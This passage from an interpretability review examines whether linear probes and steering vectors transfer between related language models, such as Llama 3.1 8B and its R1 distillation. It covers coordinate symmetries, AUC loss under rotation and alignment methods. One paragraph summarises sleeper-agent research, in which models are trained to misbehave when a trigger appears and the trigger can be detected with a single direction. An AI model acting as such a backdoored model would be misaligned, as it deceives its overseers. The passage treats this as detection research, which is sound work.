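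Models with different internal coordinates can produce identical outputs, so outputs alone can't reveal how one model's coordinates correspond to another's. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives a short proof. If someone scrambled one model's coordinates without changing its outputs, the correct matching would change, but a matching rule that used only outputs would still give the same answer. Aligning two models therefore requires either their hidden states on shared inputs or knowledge of how they were trained.

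### Are some coordinates special?

The main objection to the coordinate argument is that coordinates in trained models don't look arbitrary. If they were, each feature would be spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each (1/64 when d is 4,096), and no coordinate would stand out. But *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few do. In Llama 2 7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 reach values as large as 2,622 on certain tokens, such as the first in the text, while the median value is about 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero at a single layer stopped the model from working, but fixing them at their average did no harm, so the model appears to use them as constants.

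Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, of causing the unusually large coordinates. Adam scales each parameter's updates using running averages of that parameter's gradient, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from all other directions. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, the models learned just as well, but their residual streams no longer had unusually large coordinates.

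Later experiments also point to Adam as a cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that calculates its averages in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminates the outliers. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that no particular coordinates stand out in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent. *S2D* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the extreme values are mostly artefacts of optimisation. This is consistent with the collapse of Llama 2 7B, since a model can come to depend on large values that another training method would have avoided. Adam may not explain every large value, though, because Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish the values they studied from the better-known outliers, which are large on many tokens, and found no overlap between the two in Llama 2.

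Training does favour the coordinate axes, but a probe can transfer unchanged only if a given axis plays the same role in both models, and separate training doesn't ensure this. For example, the huge values are in coordinates 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B, but in 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral 8x7B. *QuaRot* (2024) even rotates existing models to remove their outliers, so that they can run at lower numerical precision.

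Sweeney works out how much freedom remains if the gains stay separate, as they do in released models. Arbitrary rotations are then ruled out, but the coordinates can still be reordered and have their signs flipped. Doing this to Llama 3.1 8B changed its output scores by less than 0.0001, but a shuffle with random sign flips is enough to ruin a probe. Sweeney also looked for matching coordinates in Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which were pretrained separately. Only 28 of 896 coordinates had the same partner, with the same sign, across three kinds of text.

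Further training, however, mostly leaves coordinates in place. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also accepts images, started from Llama 2 7B, and *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that its huge values are in the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. Sweeney paired the coordinates of related models by how strongly their values correlated on the same text. Every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the coordinate with the same number in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. The share of coordinates that matched was 91.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a sibling of that base model, and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation.

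This is expected, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and moving the whole network to new coordinates would take large, coordinated changes to every matrix without improving the loss. So if a probe fails on a successor, different coordinates are an unlikely explanation. The direction has probably rotated, the layer or scale has changed, or the information has been lost. These are all changes in how the model represents the property, though a change in scale is minor.

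### What a rotation costs

Tsatsos calculates how much a rotation reduces a linear probe's performance in an idealised case, where the hidden states of the two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, each with spread σ in every direction. Their centres are d′σ apart, where d′ is called the *separation*. The best linear probe points from one centre to the other.

A probe at an angle θ to this line captures only part of the distance between the centres, so the average scores of the two classes differ by d′σ cos θ (taking w to have length one). The spread of the scores within each class is still σ, because the clouds are round. Now pick a positive and a negative example at random. The difference between their scores has mean d′σ cos θ and spread σ√2, since the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

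AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. At θ = 0 the formula reduces to AUC = Φ(d′/√2), so any AUC can be converted into a separation.

Suppose the target model's own best probe has an AUC of 0.93. Since Φ(1.476) = 0.93, the separation is 1.476 × √2, or about 2.09. A source probe at 35° to that probe has 82% of this separation (cos 35° ≈ 0.82), or about 1.71, so its AUC is Φ(1.71/√2) ≈ 0.89.

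| Angle θ | cos θ | Separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 1.71 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 89.1° | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The largest angle Tsatsos measured between the safety directions of a base model and its R1 distillation was about 35°, which by this formula lowers AUC by only 0.04. Most of the loss in AUC occurs at much larger angles. The last row shows two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, whose cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A probe moved between models with unrelated coordinates would be at roughly this angle to the new model's own direction.

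The formula gives the loss relative to the target's own best probe, which may differ from the loss relative to the probe's AUC in the source model. Suppose the clouds have spread 1 in both models, and the difference between their centres is (2, 0) in the source and (2, 2) in the target. The direction has rotated by 45°. Along the source probe, (1, 0), the gap between the centres is 2 in both models, so the probe's AUC is 0.92 in both. The target's own best probe would reach 0.98, so the source probe falls short of it even though its AUC did not drop in the transfer.

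Real hidden states are also far from round. If the centres differ by (2, 0) in the target and the clouds are round with spread 1, a source probe that is 20° off lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.91. If the spread in the second coordinate is 10, the same probe picks up a lot of irrelevant variation and its AUC falls to 0.65. If that spread is 0.1, the tilt has almost no effect on the AUC. cos θ should therefore be used as Tsatsos presents it, as a reference point and not as a model of the data.

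### Why comparing probes by their cosine can mislead

Training a probe on each model and comparing the two sets of weights can't replace the transfer test, because neither a low nor a high cosine similarity shows whether the models represent the property in the same way.

A low cosine can result from *redundant coding*, in which a model represents the same property in several places. Suppose both numbers in a two-number hidden state average 1 when the answer will be yes and −1 when it will be no, each with independent noise of spread 1. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet each has an AUC of 0.92 on the same model. A hidden state with thousands of numbers has much more room for redundancy. Small differences in the training data or in the penalty on large weights can determine which of the redundant signals a probe uses.

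Tsatsos compared the weights of each base model's probe with those of the distilled model's own probe. The average cosines were between 0.67 and 0.77, lower than those between the safety directions, but the base probes still lost little AUC when applied unchanged to the distilled models. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ, and so treats these cosines as lower bounds on agreement. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the change of model.

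High cosines often come from a few very large coordinates. Suppose two vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate and values of 1 or −1 in the other 4,095, with those parts at right angles. Their cosine is 10,000/14,095, or 0.71. If the shared value is 1,000, the cosine is above 0.99, although the vectors meaningfully agree in only one coordinate. More generally, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how the hidden states of randomly chosen pairs of tokens tend to point in similar directions, so a high cosine between two raw hidden states is unremarkable.

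Subtracting one class average from the other removes whatever is constant, but variation between texts can still leave a difference by chance. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value Sun, Chen and colleagues measured averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 across texts. With 200 prompts in one class and 250 in the other, as in Tsatsos's training set, chance would typically leave a difference of about 13 in a coordinate like that. That difference could easily outweigh the thousands of coordinates with values below 1. If the base model and its successor have similar chance differences on the same prompts, their directions will look almost identical. Problems of this kind explain why Tsatsos's cosines were so unstable without rescaling.

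Rescaling stabilises the comparison, but it also changes the angle. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the first coordinate is measured in units a tenth the size, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. The model is unchanged, and a probe with suitably adjusted weights gives the same scores as before. Because the angle between two directions depends on the units, any report of a rotation should state the scaling used.

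### Changes that a probe cannot detect

Lee and Kondor suggest comparing only the parts of the hidden states that affect the probes. Given k probes, they call a direction *invisible* if moving a hidden state along it changes none of the k scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, 11 independent probes leave 4,085 of the 4,096 dimensions invisible. Two hidden states that differ only in those dimensions count as the same, which leaves an 11-dimensional space that they call the *probe-visible quotient*.

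It has been proved that if the linear probes on two models can produce the same set of scores on the same inputs, an exact linear map relates the parts of their hidden states that the probes can read. This holds even if the models have different widths and everything else in their hidden states differs. So two models can share everything a plan probe needs while looking quite dissimilar overall. Models that look very similar overall can also differ in the one direction that the probe uses. Measures of similarity between whole hidden states are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular probe will transfer.

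A property can still transfer through a set of probes when it is almost invisible to them. Lee and Kondor built a set of eight probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, but not privacy violations. Only 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations was visible to these probes. When Lee and Kondor used only that part to transfer a privacy probe to a smaller Qwen model and to Mistral 7B, the probe's AUC was still about 0.68 on both. They attribute results like this to correlations with the properties in the set.

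## Llama 3.1 8B and its R1 distillation: what transfers and what does not

The most direct test would be to train a probe for future output on Llama 3.1 8B and apply it unchanged to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, or the reverse, but nobody appears to have published one. Whether Llama's plan directions survive the distillation can therefore only be inferred from experiments on other properties. Two of these experiments move probes between the models, one with probes for the step number in a written solution and the other with probes for harmful requests. Others add a direction to the distilled model's hidden states and measure whether its behaviour changes.

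Half of the direct test has been done. The probes in *How Much is Left?* (2026) predict, at each token of an answer, how many tokens Llama 3.1 8B has left to write. The paper also tests these probes on other data sets with the same model, with mixed results. Probes trained on natural-language data did better than always guessing the new data set's median in 7 of 12 cases. A probe trained on a synthetic counting task had an average error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 172 for guessing the median.

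So a length probe can fail on new questions even when the model stays the same. A fair test on the distilled model would have to use questions on which the probe already works in Llama. It would also have to allow for the distilled model's longer answers, since a probe could rank those answers correctly by length and still be far off in its estimate of each one.

### Probes for the step number

Sun and colleagues trained probes on each of the three Llama models and applied them to the other two without retraining. For each step number, they trained a logistic regression to separate the hidden states just before that step's marker from those just before any other marker. They trained another probe to identify the hidden state just before the marker that introduces the final answer. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

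| Trained on → applied to | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base → R1 distillation | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.90 (0.86) | 0.92 (0.89) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Base → Instruct | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.91) | 0.97 (0.87) | 0.97 (0.88) | 1.00 (0.92) |
| Instruct → Base | 1.00 (0.97) | 0.97 (0.92) | 0.95 (0.81) | 0.93 (0.88) | 0.97 (0.88) |
| Instruct → R1 distillation | 0.99 (0.98) | 0.93 (0.86) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.85) | 0.87 (0.78) |
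| R1 distillation → Base | 1.00 (0.94) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.85) | 0.96 (0.91) |
| R1 distillation → Instruct | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.92 (0.80) | 0.88 (0.81) | 0.93 (0.87) | 0.98 (0.88) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the three models largely share the linear structure that distinguishes one step from another. At the best layer, 26 of the 30 accuracies are 0.90 or higher, and the four lower ones all involve the distilled model. The conclusion is probably right, but the best-layer figures overstate how reliable the transfer is.

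Each entry gives the accuracy at the layer where it was highest for that pair and step. Someone reusing a probe on a new model can't choose the layer this way, because they have no labels there. For probes moved from the base to the distilled model, the best layer was 12 for step 2, 18 for steps 3 and 4, and 2 for the answer marker. Sun and colleagues write that the averages over layers also mostly exceed 0.90, but only 17 of 36 do, and only 11 of 30 without the very easy first step. These averages are too pessimistic, because they include early layers where even a model's own probes do badly on the later steps. The most useful figure would come from a layer chosen on the source model alone, and it probably lies between the average and the best-layer accuracy.

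The accuracies are also hard to interpret because each probe separates one step from all the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the distilled model wrote 6.9 steps per problem on average, so at most about 14.5% of steps are a step 4. If the test set includes every step, a classifier that never predicts "step 4" has an accuracy of at least about 0.855. The Instruct probe for step 4 reaches 0.87 on the distilled model at its best layer and averages 0.77. An accuracy of 0.87 could come from a probe that classifies 87% of each group correctly, or from one whose scores have shifted so far that it almost always predicts "not step 4".

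Sun and colleagues weighted the two classes equally in training, and probes they trained on shuffled labels averaged only 0.59 in a related test on Instruct. Their probes evidently detect something real in the model they were trained on. But the shuffled labels don't test for a shift in scores, which arises when a probe is moved to another model. AUC would have distinguished the two cases.

Probes transferred less well between Instruct and the distilled model than between either of them and the base. The bracketed figures in each row average 0.88 to 0.91 for the four pairs that include the base, and 0.85 in both directions between Instruct and the distilled model. This is to be expected, because two separate rounds of training lie between Instruct and the distilled model, and only one lies between each of them and the base.

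Step number is information about progress, so these results are not direct evidence about plans. The result for step 1 is the least informative. Every pair of models reached an accuracy of 1.00 there, which is unsurprising because the hidden state comes from the end of the prompt, where the wording is almost the same for every problem.

The answer marker comes closest to a plan, because a probe for it has to distinguish a model that is about to stop from one that is about to start another step. But the probe may be using a simpler cue. In the distilled model, a probe at the first layer identified the answer marker with an accuracy above 0.99, compared with 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in Instruct. A hidden state that early in the network holds little more than the identity of the current token, so the distilled model probably ends its reasoning with a distinctive token, such as a particular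 kind of line break.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether Instruct's final answer will be correct, which the text doesn't plainly reveal. Its AUC on GSM8K reached 0.87, whereas a classifier that saw only the number of steps got about 0.65. They did not try this probe on the other two models. When they tried it on other tasks, its AUC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, and it fell to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer prescribed a format. The step probes kept a best-layer accuracy of at least 0.85 on both MATH-500 and MMLU.

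Within one model, probes for progress carried over to new settings much better than a probe for the outcome did. If the same holds between models, we should expect plan probes to transfer less well than step probes. Sun and colleagues' evidence is also limited to the Llama 3.1 8B family and to questions that suit numbered steps.

### Probes for harmful requests

Tsatsos measured transfer more cleanly, using AUC instead of accuracy and choosing the layer without the test prompts. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, including the coordinate rescaling fitted on that model, unchanged to two successors, the R1 distillation and the developer's own chat version. A new probe trained on each successor served as a comparison. The table shows the results on XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words.

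| Base model | Successor | AUC on the base | AUC on the successor | AUC of a retrained probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distillation | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 distillation | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distillation | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
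| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The probe's AUC dropped by only 0.011 from Llama to its distillation. The gap to the retrained probe is 0.033, which better measures the loss from reusing the probe, because the distilled model separates safe from unsafe prompts slightly more cleanly than the base does. The reused probe's AUC is close to the 0.89 that the cos θ formula gives for a 35° rotation. In all four families, the probe kept somewhat more of the separation between the classes in the distilled model than the formula predicts (88% against 82% for Llama), perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. The change in AUC was not clearly related to the rotation angle across the eight pairs.

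The small drop for Llama is uncertain. Its nominal 95% interval runs from −0.034 to +0.012, and Tsatsos warns that this is too narrow because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven groups of training prompts. When Tsatsos used layer 17 throughout, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.870. Most of that loss came from prompts about historical events, where the AUC fell by 0.125, and privacy, where it fell by 0.062. The average loss can therefore be small even when the loss on one kind of prompt is considerable. The agreement between the four families is more reassuring than any single interval.

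To test whether the 35° rotation meant that distillation had interfered with the model's representation of harm in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt started with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median.

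The control directions rotated by similar amounts. In three families the safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits, and in the fourth slightly less, by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be a general effect of this kind of distillation. A plan direction may well rotate by a similar amount, in which case the probe would lose little, but all 39 directions concern the prompt rather than what the model goes on to write.

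The Llama probe looks weaker on Tsatsos's second set of prompts. This set combines 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless but alarming ones from the OR-Bench benchmark with 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. On the OR-Bench prompts alone, the probe had an AUC of 0.669 on its own base model, while a classifier given only the text reached 0.640, and their intervals overlap. On the distilled model, the same probe scored 0.711, nearly matching a retrained probe's 0.713.

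In this case the probe transferred almost perfectly, but it added little beyond the wording of the prompt. This weakens the inference from harmful requests to plans. Both models receive the same words, so a probe that mainly detects alarming wording should still work after distillation even if deeper representations have changed. On XSTest, the Llama probe beat the text-only baseline by 0.18, so it detected more than wording there, but the size of that margin depends on the prompts.

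The choice of comparison prompts matters just as much. With the Alpaca instructions as the harmless class, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998, which would have hidden the difficulty. On the base model, the Llama probe at its default threshold flagged 59% of the toxic prompts, 35% of the harmless but alarming ones and 1% of the ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 22% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a larger drop than changing the model caused in the AUC.

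Tsatsos did not measure behaviour or run a causal test. The labels reflect what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and the chat versions received raw prompts outside their normal chat format. DeepSeek made all the distilled models with one recipe, starting from either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1. The biggest limitation for applying these results to plans is that harmfulness is a property of the input, whereas a plan probe has to predict what the model writes, which distillation changed.

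### Other probes moved from base to chat models

Probes for other properties have also mostly kept working after chat training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes to separate true from false statements on the base version of Mistral 7B, then tested them on the Instruct version. On statements about cities, the transferred probe was 95.8% accurate, and a probe trained on Instruct was 95.9% accurate. On Spanish–English translations, the transferred probe did better, at 88.8% to 84.1%, so a retrained probe is not a strict upper limit, since it can overfit its training examples. The paper reports consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

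Tsatsos names *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* by Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) as the closest precedent. They found that probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruction-tuned versions. Tsatsos also describes work by Galichin and colleagues (2026), who studied individual features of base and chat models in three families, including Llama 3, and found that the base model's features stay relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns. With such changes, a probe could still work on average but get different cases wrong.

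Work on sleeper agents comes somewhat closer to detecting plans. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to misbehave. According to Tsatsos's account, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could detect the trigger with a single direction, which worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals as long as they had the same base model. This direction can be used to predict misbehaviour before it starts, but a reader who knew what to look for could make the same prediction from the prompt alone.

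*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions in dilemmas and recorded hidden states both at the end of the prompt and after the model had answered. Its models include 13 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. Hidden states represented a completed decision more clearly than an upcoming one, as one would expect if part of the signal comes from the answer itself. The study tested transfer between sets of dilemmas, but the same recordings would also suit a test of transfer between base and instruction-tuned versions. One obstacle to such a test is that base models often fail to answer in a usable form, which leaves no label for the upcoming decision.

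### Directions that change behaviour

The closest evidence for a plan direction shared by Llama and its distillation comes from steering. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons its current approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They had the distilled model reason through 300 prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked.

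They then averaged the hidden states at layer 10 over a window from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the overall average. This window usually falls at the start of the sentence before the backtrack, before any "Wait" appears. They also ran the same text through the base model and computed a second vector from its hidden states alone.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model's hidden states as it generated text made the distilled model backtrack much more often. The effect was about as large as with the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation connected a direction already present in Llama 3.1 8B to a new behaviour.

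The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74. This is high for 4,096 dimensions, but the vectors come from raw hidden states, so a few very large coordinates may account for part of the similarity. The behavioural result doesn't depend on the cosine. Ward and colleagues also checked that the base vector doesn't simply promote words such as "wait" in the model's output matrix. The base vector had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, though noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

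Ward and colleagues did not test a text-only baseline, so this direction may not represent planned backtracking. The base model received text that the distilled model had written, and the sentence before a backtrack might contain a doubtful claim or an obvious mistake. Both models could represent the doubt, but only the distilled model would have learned to respond to it by backtracking. Ward and colleagues similarly suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

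The direction did poorly as a probe. Hidden states had a positive component along it at many tokens throughout the text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent or failed to backtrack when it was present. The result also comes from only one reasoning model, and backtracking was measured mostly by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When the researchers checked by hand, about 83% of the sentences flagged by keyword were genuine backtracking. They present the finding as an existence proof, and it is convincing as one for steering.

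Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, got nearly the opposite result for a different property. They wrote 470 questions designed to trigger a cognitive bias, such as ignoring how common something is, and measured how often each model gave the biased answer. The Instruct version of Llama gave it on 33.2% of the questions and the distilled model on 25.5%. They used a linear probe on hidden states from before the answer to find a direction for the bias.

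In the Instruct model, adding this direction at different strengths moved the rate of tempting answers smoothly between 31% and 69% on the three types of question where the models were most vulnerable. None of the outputs became incoherent. In the distilled model, Liu and Sreedhar tried adding the direction at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The rate varied by only 5 percentage points over the full range of strengths, with no consistent trend. A linear probe could still decode the bias distinction from the distilled model's hidden states.

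Liu and Sreedhar don't specify in their summary whether the direction for the distilled model came from Instruct's probe or from a probe trained on the distilled model itself. If it came from Instruct's probe, a rotation between the two models could partly explain why it didn't control the bias in the distilled model. If it came from the distilled model's own probe, then a direction that predicts the bias well in that model doesn't control it. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that stronger, better calibrated or more flexible interventions would work.

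Other steering results fall between these two. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve reasoning transfer to other models from the same family. These vectors are optimised directly for their effect on the source model's behaviour, so they have to lie along directions that change it. A probe direction is trained only to predict a label and need not affect behaviour.

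In an exploratory and unreviewed write-up, Maruyama and Pace took directions for harmfulness from different stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and used them to steer the final Instruct version. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and those from after pretraining had a much larger one. The directions' AUC on ordinary test prompts did not reflect this difference, since it was about 0.9 or higher at every stage, even near the start of training.

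### How reading can transfer when steering does not

A probe and a steering vector make different demands on the target model. A probe with weights w needs the score w·x to differ between the two classes. For steering, what matters is how the later layers respond to the hidden state. Suppose, as a simplification, that the relevant behaviour depends on the hidden state only through u·x, where u is some other direction. Adding αw to the hidden state then changes that quantity by

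u·(x + αw) − u·x = α(u·w)

If u and w are at right angles, steering has no effect, however well the probe predicts the label.

The earlier example of redundant coding shows how this could happen. Both numbers in the hidden state predict the answer. Suppose the later layers of the source model depend on the first number, while those of the successor depend on the second. The probe (1, 0) has an AUC of 0.92 in both models, because the first number still predicts the answer in the successor. But adding 3 × (1, 0) to the hidden state shifts the number that the later layers depend on by 3 in the source and doesn't change it in the successor. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier evidence that probes can decode information that a model doesn't use.

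Ward and colleagues' results fit the same account, with the models' roles reversed. The base model has the direction, but its later layers don't use it to produce backtracking. Distillation changed those layers so that they do. Comparing the two models' hidden states at layer 10 would not reveal this change, because it is in the layers after that.

Rotation alone probably doesn't explain Liu and Sreedhar's result. Tsatsos measured angles of 24° and 35° between the safety direction of the Llama base and those of its two successors, so the successors' directions can be at most about 59° apart. If the bias direction rotates by similar amounts, at least half of the push (cos 59° ≈ 0.51) would still lie along the distilled model's own direction. Halving the push should weaken the effect, but probably not enough to shrink the range from 37.5 percentage points to 5 and leave no trend in the remaining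 variation.

The strength of the intervention is a more plausible explanation. Liu and Sreedhar used vectors of a fixed scale, and the same vector disturbs a model less when its hidden states are larger. In some of their additional checks on the distilled model, the intervention barely changed the output probabilities at the prompt, so the lack of effect there is weak evidence. Ward and colleagues' vector also worked only at moderate strengths and not at small ones. The distilled model may also be less affected because it reasons at length before it answers, which gives it many chances to correct an early push towards the tempting answer.

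Steering with a direction can also transfer between models when probing with it does not. Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Suppose there are five independent, normally distributed signals, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model backtracks whenever their sum exceeds 4.59, which happens about 2% of the time. A probe for one signal has an AUC of roughly 0.79, and even among the 2% of cases with the highest values of that signal, only about one in seven leads to backtracking. But adding 4 to the same signal in every case raises the rate of backtracking from 2% to about 40%. A direction that steers the distilled model strongly can therefore make a poor probe for it, and Ward and colleagues' success at steering with the base model's vector is not evidence that a backtracking probe would transfer.

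## Separately trained models: unchanged transfer and transfer through a map

A base model and its successors largely share their coordinates, so a probe can often move between them without adjustment. Models trained from scratch by different companies don't share coordinates, so a probe moved between them unchanged should fail even if both models represent the property in the same way. Experiments support this prediction. They also show that many probes work again once a researcher maps both models' hidden states into common coordinates, although it is harder to tell how much of that success comes from the models and how much from the mapping method.

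### Unchanged transfer and its baselines

A probe can be transferred unchanged only between models whose hidden states have the same width. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct have the same width and depth. Bakker and Louizos trained linear probes at layer 25 of each model and applied each model's probes to the other. The probes used the hidden state at the end of a multiple-choice question to predict either the option the model was about to choose or the correct option. The questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU, each in a two-option and a four-option version.

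The average AUC was 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes that stayed on their own model. But the individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, and someone who saw only the highest might call it partial transfer. In a model with unrelated coordinates, the old probe points in what is effectively a random direction. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction can pick up part of the difference between the classes, with either sign. AUCs well above and well below 0.5 are therefore what one should expect by chance. (Reversing the probe that scored 0.196 would give 0.804, but nobody could know to reverse it without labels from the new model.)

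The right baseline matters for other measures too. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict how much each step of a moral argument draws on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They measured error as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the labels and grows as the two differ more. When tested on the models they were trained on, the probes had 16.8% to 22.2% lower error than the step prior, a baseline that predicts from the step number alone.

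If the baseline's error is 1, the probes' errors lie between 0.778 and 0.832, so an increase of 20% to 29% would cancel their advantage. A probe whose error rose by a third on another model could easily do worse than giving that model's average answer for each step, even though the increase might look like partial transfer. Moving these probes would also require a change of layer, because they worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen.

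### Four ways to put two models in common coordinates

*Relative representations* describe a hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and not by its coordinates. Moschella and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023. Bakker and Louizos use it to move probes as follows:

1. Choose the anchors, for example 300 trivia questions, and run both models on them.
2. For each training example, calculate the angle between its hidden state and each anchor's hidden state in the source model. The result is a list of 300 angles.
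3. Train a linear probe on these lists.
4. For each new example on the target model, calculate the angles to the target's own hidden states for the same anchors, then apply the source model's probe to the list.

The angles between a hidden state and a set of anchors stay the same if another model rotates or reflects the space, but not if it stretches the space unevenly. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives angles of about 18° and 72°. If another model stores the two numbers in the opposite order, the hidden state is (1, 3) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the angles are the same. If the other model instead makes the first number ten times larger, the hidden state is (30, 1), the first anchor is at (10, 0), and the angles change to about 2° and 88°.

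Bakker and Louizos usually join the hidden states from all layers into one vector before calculating the angles. For Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 131,072 numbers. The probe still receives only one angle per anchor, so the two models can differ in width and depth, and nobody has to match their layers.

An *orthogonal Procrustes map* is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one model's hidden states as close as possible to the other's. Let the rows of X and Y be the target and source models' hidden states, respectively, on the same n inputs. The map is the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between the mapped target states and their paired source states. The exact solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

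An *affine map* turns x into Mx + c, where M can be any matrix and c any vector. It can stretch and shift hidden states as well as rotate them, and can change their number of dimensions. *Model stitching* is a way to check how much the map has preserved by feeding one model's mapped hidden state into the later layers of the other model, which continue the computation.

The fourth method doesn't fit a map at all. A logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of its weights always arrives at a weighted sum of its training examples:

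w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Any part of w at right angles to all the examples would increase the penalty without changing their scores, so training removes it and leaves w as a sum of the examples xᵢ with weights αᵢ. The difference between two class averages is a simple case, with one weight for all positive examples and another for all negative ones. Moving the probe to the target model means running that model on the same n inputs and replacing each xᵢ with the target's hidden state, while keeping the weights αᵢ. If the target is a rotated copy of the source, the new probe gives exactly the same scores as the old one.

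This last method has a drawback for plans because the numbers αᵢ depend on what the source model wrote. If the source answers a prompt at length and the target answers it briefly, that prompt will shift a length probe in the wrong direction.

| Method | Data needed from the target | Differences it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | a few hundred unlabelled inputs | rotation, reflection, overall scale, width | similar angles between examples in both models |
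| Procrustes map | hidden states for paired inputs | rotation, reflection | hidden states with the same overall shape |
| Affine map | the same, ideally many more inputs than dimensions | rotation, shift, stretching, width | a roughly linear relation between the models |
| Weighted sum of examples | the probe's training inputs, run again | rotation, reflection, width | similar dot products between examples, and labels that hold for both models |

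### What anchors recover

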